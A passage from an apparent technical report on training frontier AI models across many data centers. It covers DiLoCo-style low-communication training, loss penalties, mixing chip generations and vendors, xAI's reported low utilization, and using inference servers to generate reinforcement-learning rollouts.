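The simple exchange-time formula also leaves out congestion at the receiving site. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, found that gradients arriving from another site can collide with local traffic and overflow the switches, because the sender is too far away to slow down in time. On a 200 Tbps link with a 21-millisecond round trip, it could send about 525 GB before a signal to slow down reached it. They propose holding the overflow in extra memory near the destination, which shortened steps by up to 14% in simulations.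 Meta uses switches with large buffers on its longer links for a similar reason. An organizer might need to install buffering equipment even where it had plenty of fiber.

### Slow and failed sites

In a synchronous run, every site waits for the slowest one. Suppose 24 equal sites share a run, and one drops to 80% of its normal speed. The fleet has lost less than 1% of its computing power, but the computation in each step takes 25% longer. The organizer can avoid most of this loss by giving the slow site a smaller share of the batch. This works better for lasting differences in speed than for delays that change from one step to the next.

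If a whole site fails, the run stops unless the software can continue without it. Google already has software that does this when part of a run fails. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour. When a group of TPUs failed, the rest continued at about 97% of full throughput, and each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. Losing one of 24 equal sites would similarly leave about 96% of the computing power.

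The failed site would need an up-to-date copy of the model before it could rejoin. The training software has to store about 16 bytes per parameter in total, so a 72-trillion-parameter model takes up 1.15 petabytes. Sending that at 200 Tbps would take about 46 seconds if the link carried nothing else.

Cable cuts are another risk. If one link in a ring breaks, the sites can still reach each other by going the other way around the ring, but a second break divides them into two groups. Meta sometimes spreads its connections between regions over many switches so that one failure affects fewer connections. This takes more fiber and is harder to manage than connecting switches in matching pairs.

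### Why a few large sites are better than many small ones

In a ring, each link has to carry the whole gradient regardless of how many chips are at either end, so a small site needs the same long-distance connection as a large one. The switches in Epoch AI's design would cost about $4.8 million per site, which is $10 per H100e at a campus with 470,000 H100e and $300 per H100e at a site with 16,000.

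The small site also might not be able to use the connection. If it has 16,000 H100s, each with a 400 Gb/s network port, it can send 6.4 Pbps in total, but Epoch AI's ring would require 12 Pbps, with 6 Pbps going to each neighbor. The model would also barely fit in the site's memory, because the data structures needed to train it take up 1.15 petabytes, or 90% of the 1.28 petabytes on the chips.

Neighboring sites could share one copy of the model by each taking some of its layers. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested this kind of pipeline across data centers with Huawei chips and cut its idle share by up to 79%. However, splitting the model this way makes the sites more dependent on each other, because a failure at one leaves the others with an incomplete model.

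Failures also become more frequent as the number of sites grows. If each site is available 99% of the time and sites fail independently, all 24 sites in a large-campus run would be available at the same time 79% of the time. With 1,000 sites, an average of ten would be unavailable. Losing 1% of the compute is tolerable, but sites would constantly leave and rejoin, and each change could briefly stop the rest.

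Epoch AI concluded that a network of more than 1,000 sites would need different methods and bring little benefit. That makes sense for a company deciding where to build, since it can choose larger sites, but an organizer of existing chips has to use them where they are. The 86 sites that Epoch AI tracked in September 2026 had only 44% of the world's AI compute, so leaving out the smaller and unlisted sites could exclude more than half of it.

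## Training methods that synchronize rarely

Many existing links between campuses are too slow to carry gradients after every step of a large run. Low-communication training avoids most of that traffic by having each group of chips train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Developers have trained models with up to 72 billion parameters this way. The combined model usually learns somewhat less from the same compute, and this penalty grows with the number of groups.

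### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-studied method, whose name stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. All groups begin a round with the same parameters, θ. Group m trains on its own share of the data for H steps with an ordinary optimizer and ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ. It then sends out its net change, θ − θₘ. A second update rule, called the outer optimizer, treats the average of these changes as if it were a gradient:

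**Δ = average of (θ − θₘ) over all groups**

**v ← 0.9 × v + Δ**

**θ ← θ − η × (Δ + 0.9 × v)**

Here v is the momentum, a sum of the changes from this and earlier rounds that gives older changes less weight, and η is the outer learning rate, which sets the size of the update. Every group starts the next round from the new θ. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.96. Then Δ is 0.07, and plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.93. DiLoCo adds momentum because plain averaging performed poorly in the original experiments.

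The net change has one number per parameter, so each exchange is as large as a gradient exchange, and the saving comes from exchanging less often. In Epoch AI's design for a 72-trillion-parameter model, the sites exchange 1.15 petabits every 4.8 seconds, an average of 240 Tbps. With 100 local steps between exchanges, they would exchange the same amount every 8 minutes, an average of 2.4 Tbps. If the chips waited for each exchange, they would then be idle about 1% of the time on a 200 Tbps link, instead of 55%. On a 3.2 Tbps link they would be idle 43% of the time, and an ordinary business connection would be far too slow.

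Cutting a run's traffic can reduce the bandwidth it needs by a much smaller factor. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 across data centers. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 687 Gb/s, and DiLoCo with 100 local steps between exchanges needed 72 Gb/s. The reduction is only about tenfold because the chips in basic DiLoCo stop and wait during each exchange.

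### Sending parts, overlapping and compressing

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the waiting by having groups exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule, instead of all the parameters at once. Each layer still gets H local steps between exchanges, so total traffic stays the same. But a 24-layer model sent three layers at a time needs only an eighth of the peak bandwidth.

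The groups also keep training while a part is in transit. When the combined version arrives, each group merges it with its own parameters, which have changed in the meantime. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers recommend at most five. Five steps of Epoch AI's design would last 24 seconds, a thousand times longer than light takes to travel around its ring of sites, so distance would hardly matter.

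Finally, the groups compress their changes to 4 bits per number before sending them, then add them up at full precision. This did no measurable harm, but setting some of the values to zero did.

With all these changes, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45, the same as with ordinary training. The groups exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. Exchanging only every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and compression cut it by another factor of four. However, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues used only two groups in their main experiments, and they named scaling efficiently to more groups as the most needed next step.

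The changes may also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tried a five-step overlap on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sending the parameters all at once instead of in parts. Training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with those from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. This suggests that sending the parameters in parts helps keep training stable as well as saving bandwidth.

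### Letting groups proceed without waiting

In Streaming DiLoCo, all groups must still advance together, so a failed site stops the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group sends parts of its model to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of groups, allows a short grace period for late ones, and combines the parts it has received, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A failed group can copy the current model from another group and rejoin while the others keep training.

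In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed once a year, at least three times as often as in Meta's records. Ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue did useful work 58% of the time. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%, and using 16 groups raised it to 93%. These figures are simulated, and the real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

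In one of those experiments, eight groups in four US regions trained a 12-billion-parameter model over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, according to Google DeepMind (2026). The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in a single data center. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the researchers acknowledge that a serious attempt at it would have reserved more bandwidth.

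An organizer could also add sites during a run. In another test, a run that temporarily expanded from four groups to 16 finished in 62% of the original time. Its final loss was 0.23% higher.

### The loss penalty

Charles and colleagues have the most systematic evidence on model quality. They tuned DiLoCo and ordinary training separately at each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the results to choose settings for larger models. The groups synchronized every 30 steps. The table shows the change in loss relative to ordinary training on the same data, so a positive number is worse.

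| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is the best reason to expect the method to work at very large scale. But with four groups, the penalty was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models imply that training with four groups should overtake ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters, but it still trailed at 10 billion. Better tuning of the 10-billion-parameter run might have changed the result.

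Even a small rise in loss can be expensive, because loss falls slowly as compute increases. On the study's own scaling law, making up the 1.1% penalty at 2.4 billion parameters would take about 25% more compute. A joint fit to all the tuned models gives

**loss ≈ 19.2 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116**

for N parameters and M groups. To offset the effect of more groups, N has to grow in proportion to M^0.12. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of N, so the compute needed rises roughly with M^0.24. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated a slightly smaller penalty from the same study.

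| Groups | Extra compute factor, extending Epoch AI's estimate | Extra compute factor, joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 9 |

By this estimate, a run across 24 large campuses would waste about half its compute. The study tested at most eight groups, so the lower rows are little more than guesses. The joint fit also assumes the same percentage penalty at every model size, which is probably too pessimistic for large models.

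The 2026 experiments had encouraging but mixed results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared DiLoCo using eight groups with ordinary training at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The two methods' average scores on text tasks were within a point of each other. On image tasks, DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes, but it scored 1.5 points higher when a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 26 billion. More groups made the run more resilient to failures, but with 16 groups and the smaller amount of data, the average image score fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The researchers also cite work by Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

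### Batch size still matters

Rare synchronization doesn't remove the limit on useful batch size. With a fixed amount of data, adding groups means each group processes fewer tokens per step or all groups take fewer steps. If 24 groups shared the 1.1-billion-token batch from Epoch AI's design, each would get 46 million tokens per step. Each chip would process as many tokens per step as in ordinary training, so the problems of dividing small pieces of work among many chips would remain.

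DiLoCo tolerates larger batches. In the fit by Charles and colleagues, the best total batch grows with M^0.34, much more slowly than the number of groups, M, so 24 groups could use about 2.9 times the batch of a single group. If the same factor applied to the less optimistic critical batch size for a 2,000-trillion-token run, steps could last about 3.5 seconds instead of 1.2.

The original DiLoCo experiments show the diminishing returns. Each group kept the same batch size and number of steps, so more groups meant more total compute. Going from 8 to 64 groups used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model had only 150 million parameters, and a larger one trained on more data could probably benefit from more groups.

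The same experiments compared ways to use a fixed amount of compute. Ordinary training with an eightfold batch reached a perplexity of 15.30, and DiLoCo with eight groups and 500 local steps did better. Ordinary training with the original batch size and eight times as many steps did better still, at 14.72, but took eight times as long. DiLoCo may therefore suit an organizer with many chips and little time.

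### What each group still needs

In DiLoCo, every group holds the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, which announces the company's own distributed model, points out that the smallest participant's memory therefore limits the model's size. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter design would nearly fill the memory of 16,000 H100s, so smaller sites couldn't form groups of their own. A dense model with 4 trillion parameters would need about 800 H100s to hold its parameters and optimizer data, and more memory for intermediate results.

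DiLoCo also stores the shared parameters and the outer momentum, which raises the memory needed for parameters and optimizer data by two-thirds. Engineers can keep most of this extra data in the servers' ordinary memory, leaving an overhead of about 2% on the chips for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Some methods divide the model among participants. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes assigning different experts to different participants, which reduces the memory each one needs. Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on about 1,700 consumer graphics chips by splitting the layers among participants and compressing the data sent between them. These methods could let smaller sites take part, but the participants depend on one another more closely than in DiLoCo, and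 the tested models are far smaller than the model a consolidated run would train.

DiLoCo can eliminate the need for most of the bandwidth between sites, but the chips within each DiLoCo group still synchronize at every step, so each site needs its own training network.

### Runs over the public internet

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, was the first large test outside a major company. Participants took 100 local steps between exchanges and compressed their changes to 8 bits. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 7 minutes, so the chips were training about 84% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model performed about as well as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model with similar training compute.

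Covenant-72B followed in 2026. TAO Daily's *Templar’s Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* reports that more than 70 participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes about 20 participants with eight Blackwell chips each, or roughly 400 H100e in total. The counts may differ because only about 20 participants took part at any one time. According to 0G, which promotes a competing method, the developers compressed the exchanged data 146-fold, and the model slightly outperformed Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, on a test of general knowledge. Import AI compares it to ordinary models from 2023 or 2024.

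| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | How many times larger the reference case is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in Google's 2025 scaling study | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 3.4 million |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, failure test | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3e22 FLOP | 1.4 million |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 FLOP | 680,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 FLOP | 86,000 |

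Covenant-72B may not be the largest internet training run by compute, since Epoch AI estimates that three earlier ones, including INTELLECT-1, used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. Whichever run was largest used around a thousandth of Grok 4's compute.

Epoch AI found that the compute in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, but doubted they would catch up with the frontier this decade. Its main reason was that volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. An organizer who could rent or requisition whole campuses wouldn't have that problem, so the small size of internet runs isn't strong evidence that a consolidated run would fail.

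### The gap in scale

About 24 large campuses could hold most of the American fleet, and researchers have tested training with that many groups, but their groups were far smaller. Nobody has published a DiLoCo run with hundreds of thousands of chips in each group and a model with trillions of parameters.

Supporters have reasons to expect the method to work at that size. Charles and colleagues found that larger models tolerated longer gaps between exchanges. Computation also tends to grow faster than communication as models get larger, which gives the groups more time to exchange their changes. Epoch AI concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible, although developers haven't tested many of the techniques together or at scale.

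An organizer also wouldn't need to synchronize as rarely as the internet projects do. With 200 Tbps between campuses, an exchange every ten steps would take 5.8 seconds for every 48 seconds of computation, and the chips could keep working during most of the exchange. Sites with petabit links between them could exchange gradients at every step and act as a single group. If 24 campuses formed six such groups, the estimated compute penalty would fall from about 2 to about 1.5.

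## Mixing chip generations, vendors and software

Training is simpler if all campuses have the same chips, whether they exchange gradients at every step or only rarely. However, the installed stock contains many kinds of chips.

A synchronized run can go only as fast as its slowest chips. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so in a run split evenly between the two, the H100s would limit the speed.

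| How the organizer divides the work | Calculation | Average speed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Every chip keeps pace with the slow half | 1.0 |
| Fast chips only | (0 + 2.5) / 2 | 1.25 |
| Shares in proportion to speed | (1 + 2.5) / 2 | 1.75 |

If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips wait 60% of the time, and the run would be faster without the slow half. Shares proportional to speed keep every chip busy, with the fast half doing 71% of the work. The whole fleet is then 40% faster than the fast half alone, so mixing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the fleet's throughput by less than 29%.

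Peak speed is a poor guide to how much work a chip can do. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on four kinds of chip from unnamed makers. The kind with the highest peak speed, more than 1.5 times that of an A100, had only 32 GB of memory. In a uniform cluster of 256, each of these chips processed 99.5 tokens per second. Chips with a lower peak speed than an A100 but 64 GB of memory processed 143.7. An organizer would therefore have to time each kind of chip on the actual model before dividing the work.

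Chip generations also differ in their links and number formats. A plan that keeps expert traffic inside a 72-chip Blackwell rack would push much of that traffic onto the slower scale-out network in a hall of eight-chip H100 servers. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while Hopper chips such as the H100 go down only to 8-bit floating point. Using 8-bit numbers for the whole run gives up the Blackwells' 4-bit speed, but letting each chip use its fastest format widens the speed gap and makes the chips round their results differently.

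### Dividing the work unevenly

In data parallelism, the organizer can give faster copies of the model more text. If one copy runs 2.5 times as fast as another, it can process five microbatches per step while the slower one processes two, and both finish at about the same time. The all-reduce then has to weight each copy's gradient by the number of tokens used to compute it. Alternatively, the organizer can build each slow copy from 2.5 times as many chips, so that all copies run at the same speed.

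In pipeline parallelism, fast chips take more layers. If two equal-sized groups of chips share a 70-layer model, the slow group could take 20 layers and the fast group 50, if they fit in its memory. The first groups in a pipeline need the most memory because they store intermediate results from more microbatches while they wait for the backward pass. Tang and colleagues therefore put the chips with the most memory first.

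Engineers disagree about which kinds of parallelism should span different types of chip. Guo (2025), in *Zorse*, argues for mixing chips within data-parallel groups as well as giving them unequal pipeline stages. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, kept the two makers' chips in separate pipeline stages. Pipeline stages only pass results to their neighbors, while data and tensor parallelism need all-reduces, whose speed is hard to predict across different networks.

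Finding a good way to divide the work among mixed chips is a large search problem. *Tangram* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding a second type of chip multiplied the number of possible plans by 10¹³ for a 40-layer model trained on 512 chips. Planning programs for mixed clusters often leave out useful techniques to keep the search manageable. One of them, Metis, produced plans up to two times slower than those of Aceso, which treats all chips as identical but can save memory by recomputing intermediate results.

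Tangram makes the problem smaller by grouping similar chips into "islands". An ordinary planner divides the work within each island, and Tangram joins the islands into a pipeline. It achieved up to 2.3 times the throughput of other planners for mixed clusters. This best-case figure compares planners, so it doesn't measure how much throughput is lost by training on mixed rather than uniform chips.

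The island approach suits a consolidated fleet because owners buy chips in bulk, so most differences are between large blocks of identical machines. Treating each block as a unit also keeps planning quick. Tang and colleagues' search took about 12 seconds for 1,408 chips of two types.

### Experiments on mixed clusters

| Experiment | Chips | Model | Throughput compared with uniform clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
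| Tang and colleagues, three kinds of chip | 768 | 100 billion parameters | 109% with a larger batch, 90% with the batch held fixed |
| Tang and colleagues, four kinds of chip | 1,024 | 100 billion parameters | 104% with a larger batch, 77% with the batch held fixed |
| Hu and colleagues, Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X | 16 | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 94% to 98% of Nvidia alone |

Tang and colleagues compared each mixed cluster's throughput with the combined throughput of its chips in separate uniform clusters. Results above 100% are possible because some chips were short of memory and had to spend time recomputing or moving data in uniform clusters. In the mixed cluster, they could take the stages that need less memory.

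The larger batches were three and four times as large as those in the uniform clusters, so each chip had as much work per step as in the uniform clusters. A consolidated run might already be near its largest useful batch, which makes the fixed-batch results more relevant. But a uniform cluster that grew three- or fourfold with the same batch would also lose efficiency, so mixing probably accounts for only part of the 10% and 23% losses.

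Dividing the work well among pipeline stages mattered more than any other optimization Tang and colleagues tested. When they gave every stage the same number of layers on a 1,408-chip cluster, steps took 26% longer. Sending data between different chips through the servers' CPUs made steps 10% longer.

Hu and colleagues used one eight-chip server from Nvidia and one from AMD. Their throughput figures are evidently per chip, since the mixed system had twice as many chips as the Nvidia one. The AMD server alone was about 97% as fast as the Nvidia server on one model and 92% on the other. The mix was therefore only 0.5% to 2% slower than the average of the two. This is good evidence that chips from different makers can work together, but these chips were almost equally fast, and a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells would be much harder to balance.

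### The software barrier

Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which looks much the same on every chip, but the software underneath differs by chipmaker. A compiler turns the model into instructions for the chip, hand-written programs called kernels perform the most demanding operations, and a communication library moves data between chips. Nvidia's software is called CUDA, AMD's is ROCm, Amazon's is Neuron and Huawei's is CANN, while Google's TPUs rely on the XLA compiler. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both use CUDA, so an organizer who uses only Nvidia chips avoids most of these differences.

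Communication libraries are a particular problem because each maker's library runs code on that maker's own chips. Nvidia's library can connect different Nvidia generations but can't perform an all-reduce with AMD or Huawei chips. General-purpose libraries can, by copying data from the chip to the server's main memory, across the network, and back to a chip. *HetCCL* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that sends data straight from one chip's memory to another's, with the main processors only directing the transfers. Each maker's chips still use their own library to do the adding. This gave 17 to 19 times the bandwidth of Gloo, a common general-purpose library, and shortened training steps by 9% and 17% for two small models.

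HetCCL took 30,000 lines of code. At 50 lines of tested code a day, an optimistic rate for this kind of work, one engineer would need 600 working days to write that much. Ten engineers would need about three months, even if they could divide the work perfectly. Tang and colleagues wrote their own communication library and a common version of more than 300 basic operations. Hu and colleagues built on PyTorch and existing libraries with similar interfaces, but training often froze and they needed "extensive debugging" to make it stable. Neither team reports how many people or months its work took.

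Some developers already have software for several makers' chips. Air Street Press counts 6 gigawatts of contracted capacity for Anthropic, 5 of which use chips from makers other than Nvidia. A developer like that could start with much of the porting done, but would still have to make the different chips work together in one run. Engineers elsewhere mostly know Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press projects that these will make up about 91% of chip mentions in AI research papers in 2026, and Huawei's Ascend 910 less than 1%.

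### Small numerical differences

Chips round each result, so the order of additions can change the answer. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256, but adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. Different makers' kernels add numbers in different orders, and the small rounding errors can build up over many layers and steps. If copies of the model apply updates on different kinds of chip, they can drift apart unless the software regularly makes them identical again.

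Tang and colleagues compared their four kinds of chip with Nvidia's A100 by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps. The average difference in loss was between 0.4% and 1.2%, within their limit of 1.5%. The loss could be higher or lower than the A100's, so these differences aren't necessarily penalties. But the limit is loose for a large run, because by the scaling law in the previous section, a final loss 1.1% higher would take about 25% more compute to make up.

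Hu and colleagues found that the loss curves of their mixed and uniform systems nearly matched over 500 steps. A test that short would catch a serious bug, but a consolidated run could have more than a million steps, and a small error might take much longer to appear. An organizer would need longer tests on every type of chip, which would delay the start of the run.

### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 is the best-known example of the supposed harm from mixing chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. According to the analysis, the site's 20,000 GB200 chips had to wait for its 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which helped reduce utilization to 11%.

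The evidence goes back to an internal memo from spring 2026 in which Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, called the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. The Information later put it at 11%, citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. That figure covered xAI's whole fleet of about 500,000 Nvidia chips, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 holds.

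These reports cite other causes of low utilization. The Information says training often comes in bursts, and chips are less busy while researchers study the results. A summary of its report, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), also cites network delays and doesn't mention mixed chips. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* attributes the low utilization to immature networking and software. It lists utilization of 43% for Meta and 46% for Google.

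The mix of chips also cannot explain such a low figure, because most of the chips were Hoppers. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that xAI added 30,000 Blackwell chips to 200,000 Hoppers in July 2025, bringing the site to 276,000 H100e. The Hoppers, H100s and H200s, have the same peak speed, so only the Blackwells would have had to wait for slower chips. If every chip had run at H100 speed, the site would have lost 17% of its computing power, reducing utilization from 40% to about 33%. xAI could have avoided this loss by using the Blackwells for separate jobs.

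The 11% figure is plausible, though it rests on one anonymous source. The claim that mixed chips caused it has little support. The figure is better evidence that a company can own hundreds of thousands of good chips and still struggle to use them.

### The largest uniform pool

Nvidia's shipments through October 2025 give a rough breakdown of the 16 million H100e in the reference case. The ranges below come from Huang's figures and Epoch AI's model.

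| Chips operating at the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 6.4–7.5 million | 40–47% |
| Hopper | 4.0–4.3 million | 25–27% |
| Both | 10.7–11.5 million | 67–72% |

Blackwell was thus the largest roughly uniform pool. It has since grown to about half of the 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026, or nearly as much as the entire reference case. The largest known block at one site is Colossus 2, which Tom's Hardware describes as entirely Blackwell. Chips in the wider pool have different amounts of memory, and some are in eight-chip servers and others in 72-chip racks, but they share a basic design and software.

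Google's TPUs might be easier to organize because one company controls so many of them. But Google's largest uniform pool was smaller than its total of 4 million operating H100e, which included Nvidia chips and several generations of TPUs.

At the end of 2025, running all the Hoppers and Blackwells at Hopper speed would have given about 7 million H100e, roughly the same as the Blackwells alone. If each chip were given work in proportion to its speed, adding the Hoppers would have been worthwhile unless mixing reduced throughput by more than 35% to 40%. Tang and colleagues had a smaller loss even with four kinds of chip and a fixed batch, though on a far smaller cluster.

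Older chips would add much less. Air Street Press lists 41,208 A100s in named clusters, compared with 461,000 Hoppers. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so those A100s have about 3% of the Hoppers' computing power. An organizer could leave them out and avoid some of the balancing and testing.

### Keeping different chips apart

An organizer can avoid most cross-vendor communication by using one type of chip at each site and having the sites exchange parameter changes rarely. Each site can then use its chip maker's compiler, kernels and communication library. With Decoupled DiLoCo, different types of chip never have to perform an all-reduce together or keep the same pace. Engineers still have to port the model to each type of chip and check that the versions agree.

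Adding the Hopper sites to the Blackwell sites is probably worthwhile despite the loss penalty from rare exchange. By the joint fit in the previous section, doubling the number of groups raises the compute needed by about 18%. If adding the Hopper sites doubled the number of groups, effective compute would still rise by 30% to 42%. This assumes that groups of unequal speed combine as well as equal ones.

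The organizer could also assign some Hopper, TPU or Trainium chips to generate rollouts. These chips wouldn't have to keep pace with the Blackwells at every step, but they would still need software that runs the same model with nearly the same results.

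## Using inference fleets to generate training data

Chips that are too slow or too poorly connected to join a training cluster can still generate data for it. Reinforcement learning offers the most such work, because generating rollouts takes much of the compute and the chips doing it barely need to communicate with each other.

### How reinforcement learning divides

Each round consists of generating rollouts, scoring them and then updating the model. Scoring may mean checking the answer to a math problem or running tests on code.

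In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts each task several times, and each attempt is weighted by comparing its score with the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and successes score 1 and failures 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

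Only the weight update needs a tightly connected cluster. Scoring mostly runs on ordinary processors, and a server that holds the whole model can generate rollouts by itself. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* report (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput rose in proportion to the number of inference servers once each ran independently.

The model has to fit in memory, though. At 4 bits per parameter, a 1-trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB, so an eight-chip H100 server with 640 GB can hold it with some room left for context. Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would need at least 57 such servers, connected by a fast network. An organizer using scattered servers therefore has to choose a smaller model.

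### What travels between the sites

New parameters go out to the rollout sites, and text with scores comes back. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters come to 16 terabits. Sending them once an hour takes

**16 terabits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 4.4 Gb/s**

for each site, where the servers can copy the parameters from one another. An ordinary 10 Gb/s business connection would deliver them in 27 minutes. Exchanging gradients for the same model every five seconds would take 3.2 Tb/s, about 700 times as much.

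Sending only the changes saves most of this traffic. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the programming-tool company Cursor, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters whose changes compressed to a few gigabytes per step. A 10 Gb/s connection would send 5 GB in four seconds. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) claims to cut the data sent roughly a hundredfold without losing information.

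The training cluster also doesn't have to send a separate copy of the model to every site. In *ECHO-2* (2026), workers pass pieces of the model along chains, and the broadcast time stays nearly constant as the fleet grows.

The return traffic is small if it consists only of text. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 rollouts per step, each with at most 65,536 tokens, so it produced at most 268 million tokens every 25 minutes. At 8 bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, that averages 11 Mb/s for the whole run. Cursor's servers also returned a record of which experts had processed each token. With 60 expert layers and eight experts per token, this record adds about a kilobyte per token and would raise INTELLECT-3's traffic to around 1.4 Gb/s.

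### How old the parameters can be

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the rollout chips wait for each update before they start the next batch. Asynchronous training lets them continue with slightly old parameters while the cluster computes new ones. The risk is that the model is then trained on attempts that its current version would no longer make.

Small delays seem harmless. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with delays of up to four steps, and its rewards rose as quickly as in synchronous training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared several maximum delays on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that eight steps worked best.

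Results for longer delays are mixed. *RLAX* (2025) accepted rollouts up to 32 steps old in its main run. A looser limit cut the average step from 75 to 45 seconds, and rewards rose faster per hour. But in a test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples, long delays slowed learning. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse of such runs to updates that push the model away from failed attempts it had already become unlikely to make. If this is right, better algorithms may allow longer delays.

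These limits are in steps, so the tolerable delay in hours depends on how long a step takes. INTELLECT-3's steps took about 25 minutes, so eight steps last about 3.3 hours, and hourly refreshes would be frequent enough. With 45-second steps, an hour is 80 steps, far beyond what anyone has shown to work. Some methods are stricter. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgments of the model's current output, tolerates little delay.

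### The main runs so far

| Run | Parameters | Chips | Rollout compute ÷ update compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion | Volunteers' chips and a central cluster, number not given | 4 to 4.5 | 78.8% on a 2024 math contest, up from 76.6% for its starting model |
| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | 106 billion, 12 billion active | 352 H200s for rollouts, 128 for updates | About 2.75, by chip count | 88.0% on a 2025 math contest, against 82.0% for its base model's own developer |
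| Composer 2, 2026 | 1.04 trillion, 32 billion active | Clusters in the US and Europe, number not given | Not given | 61.3% on Cursor's programming test, up from 36.0% for its starting model |

INTELLECT-2 shows how the delays arise. Sending out the 62 GB of parameters took 14 minutes, and collecting enough checked rollouts took another 29 in the main experiment. The total of 43 minutes is about two of the cluster's 21-minute training steps, which matches the two-step delay that Jaghouar and colleagues used, so the training chips were rarely idle.

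Strangers supplied the rollouts, so validators checked that the right model had generated them. Checking took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the rollouts. An organizer might want the same check on requisitioned chips, because their owners could have reasons to return bad data.

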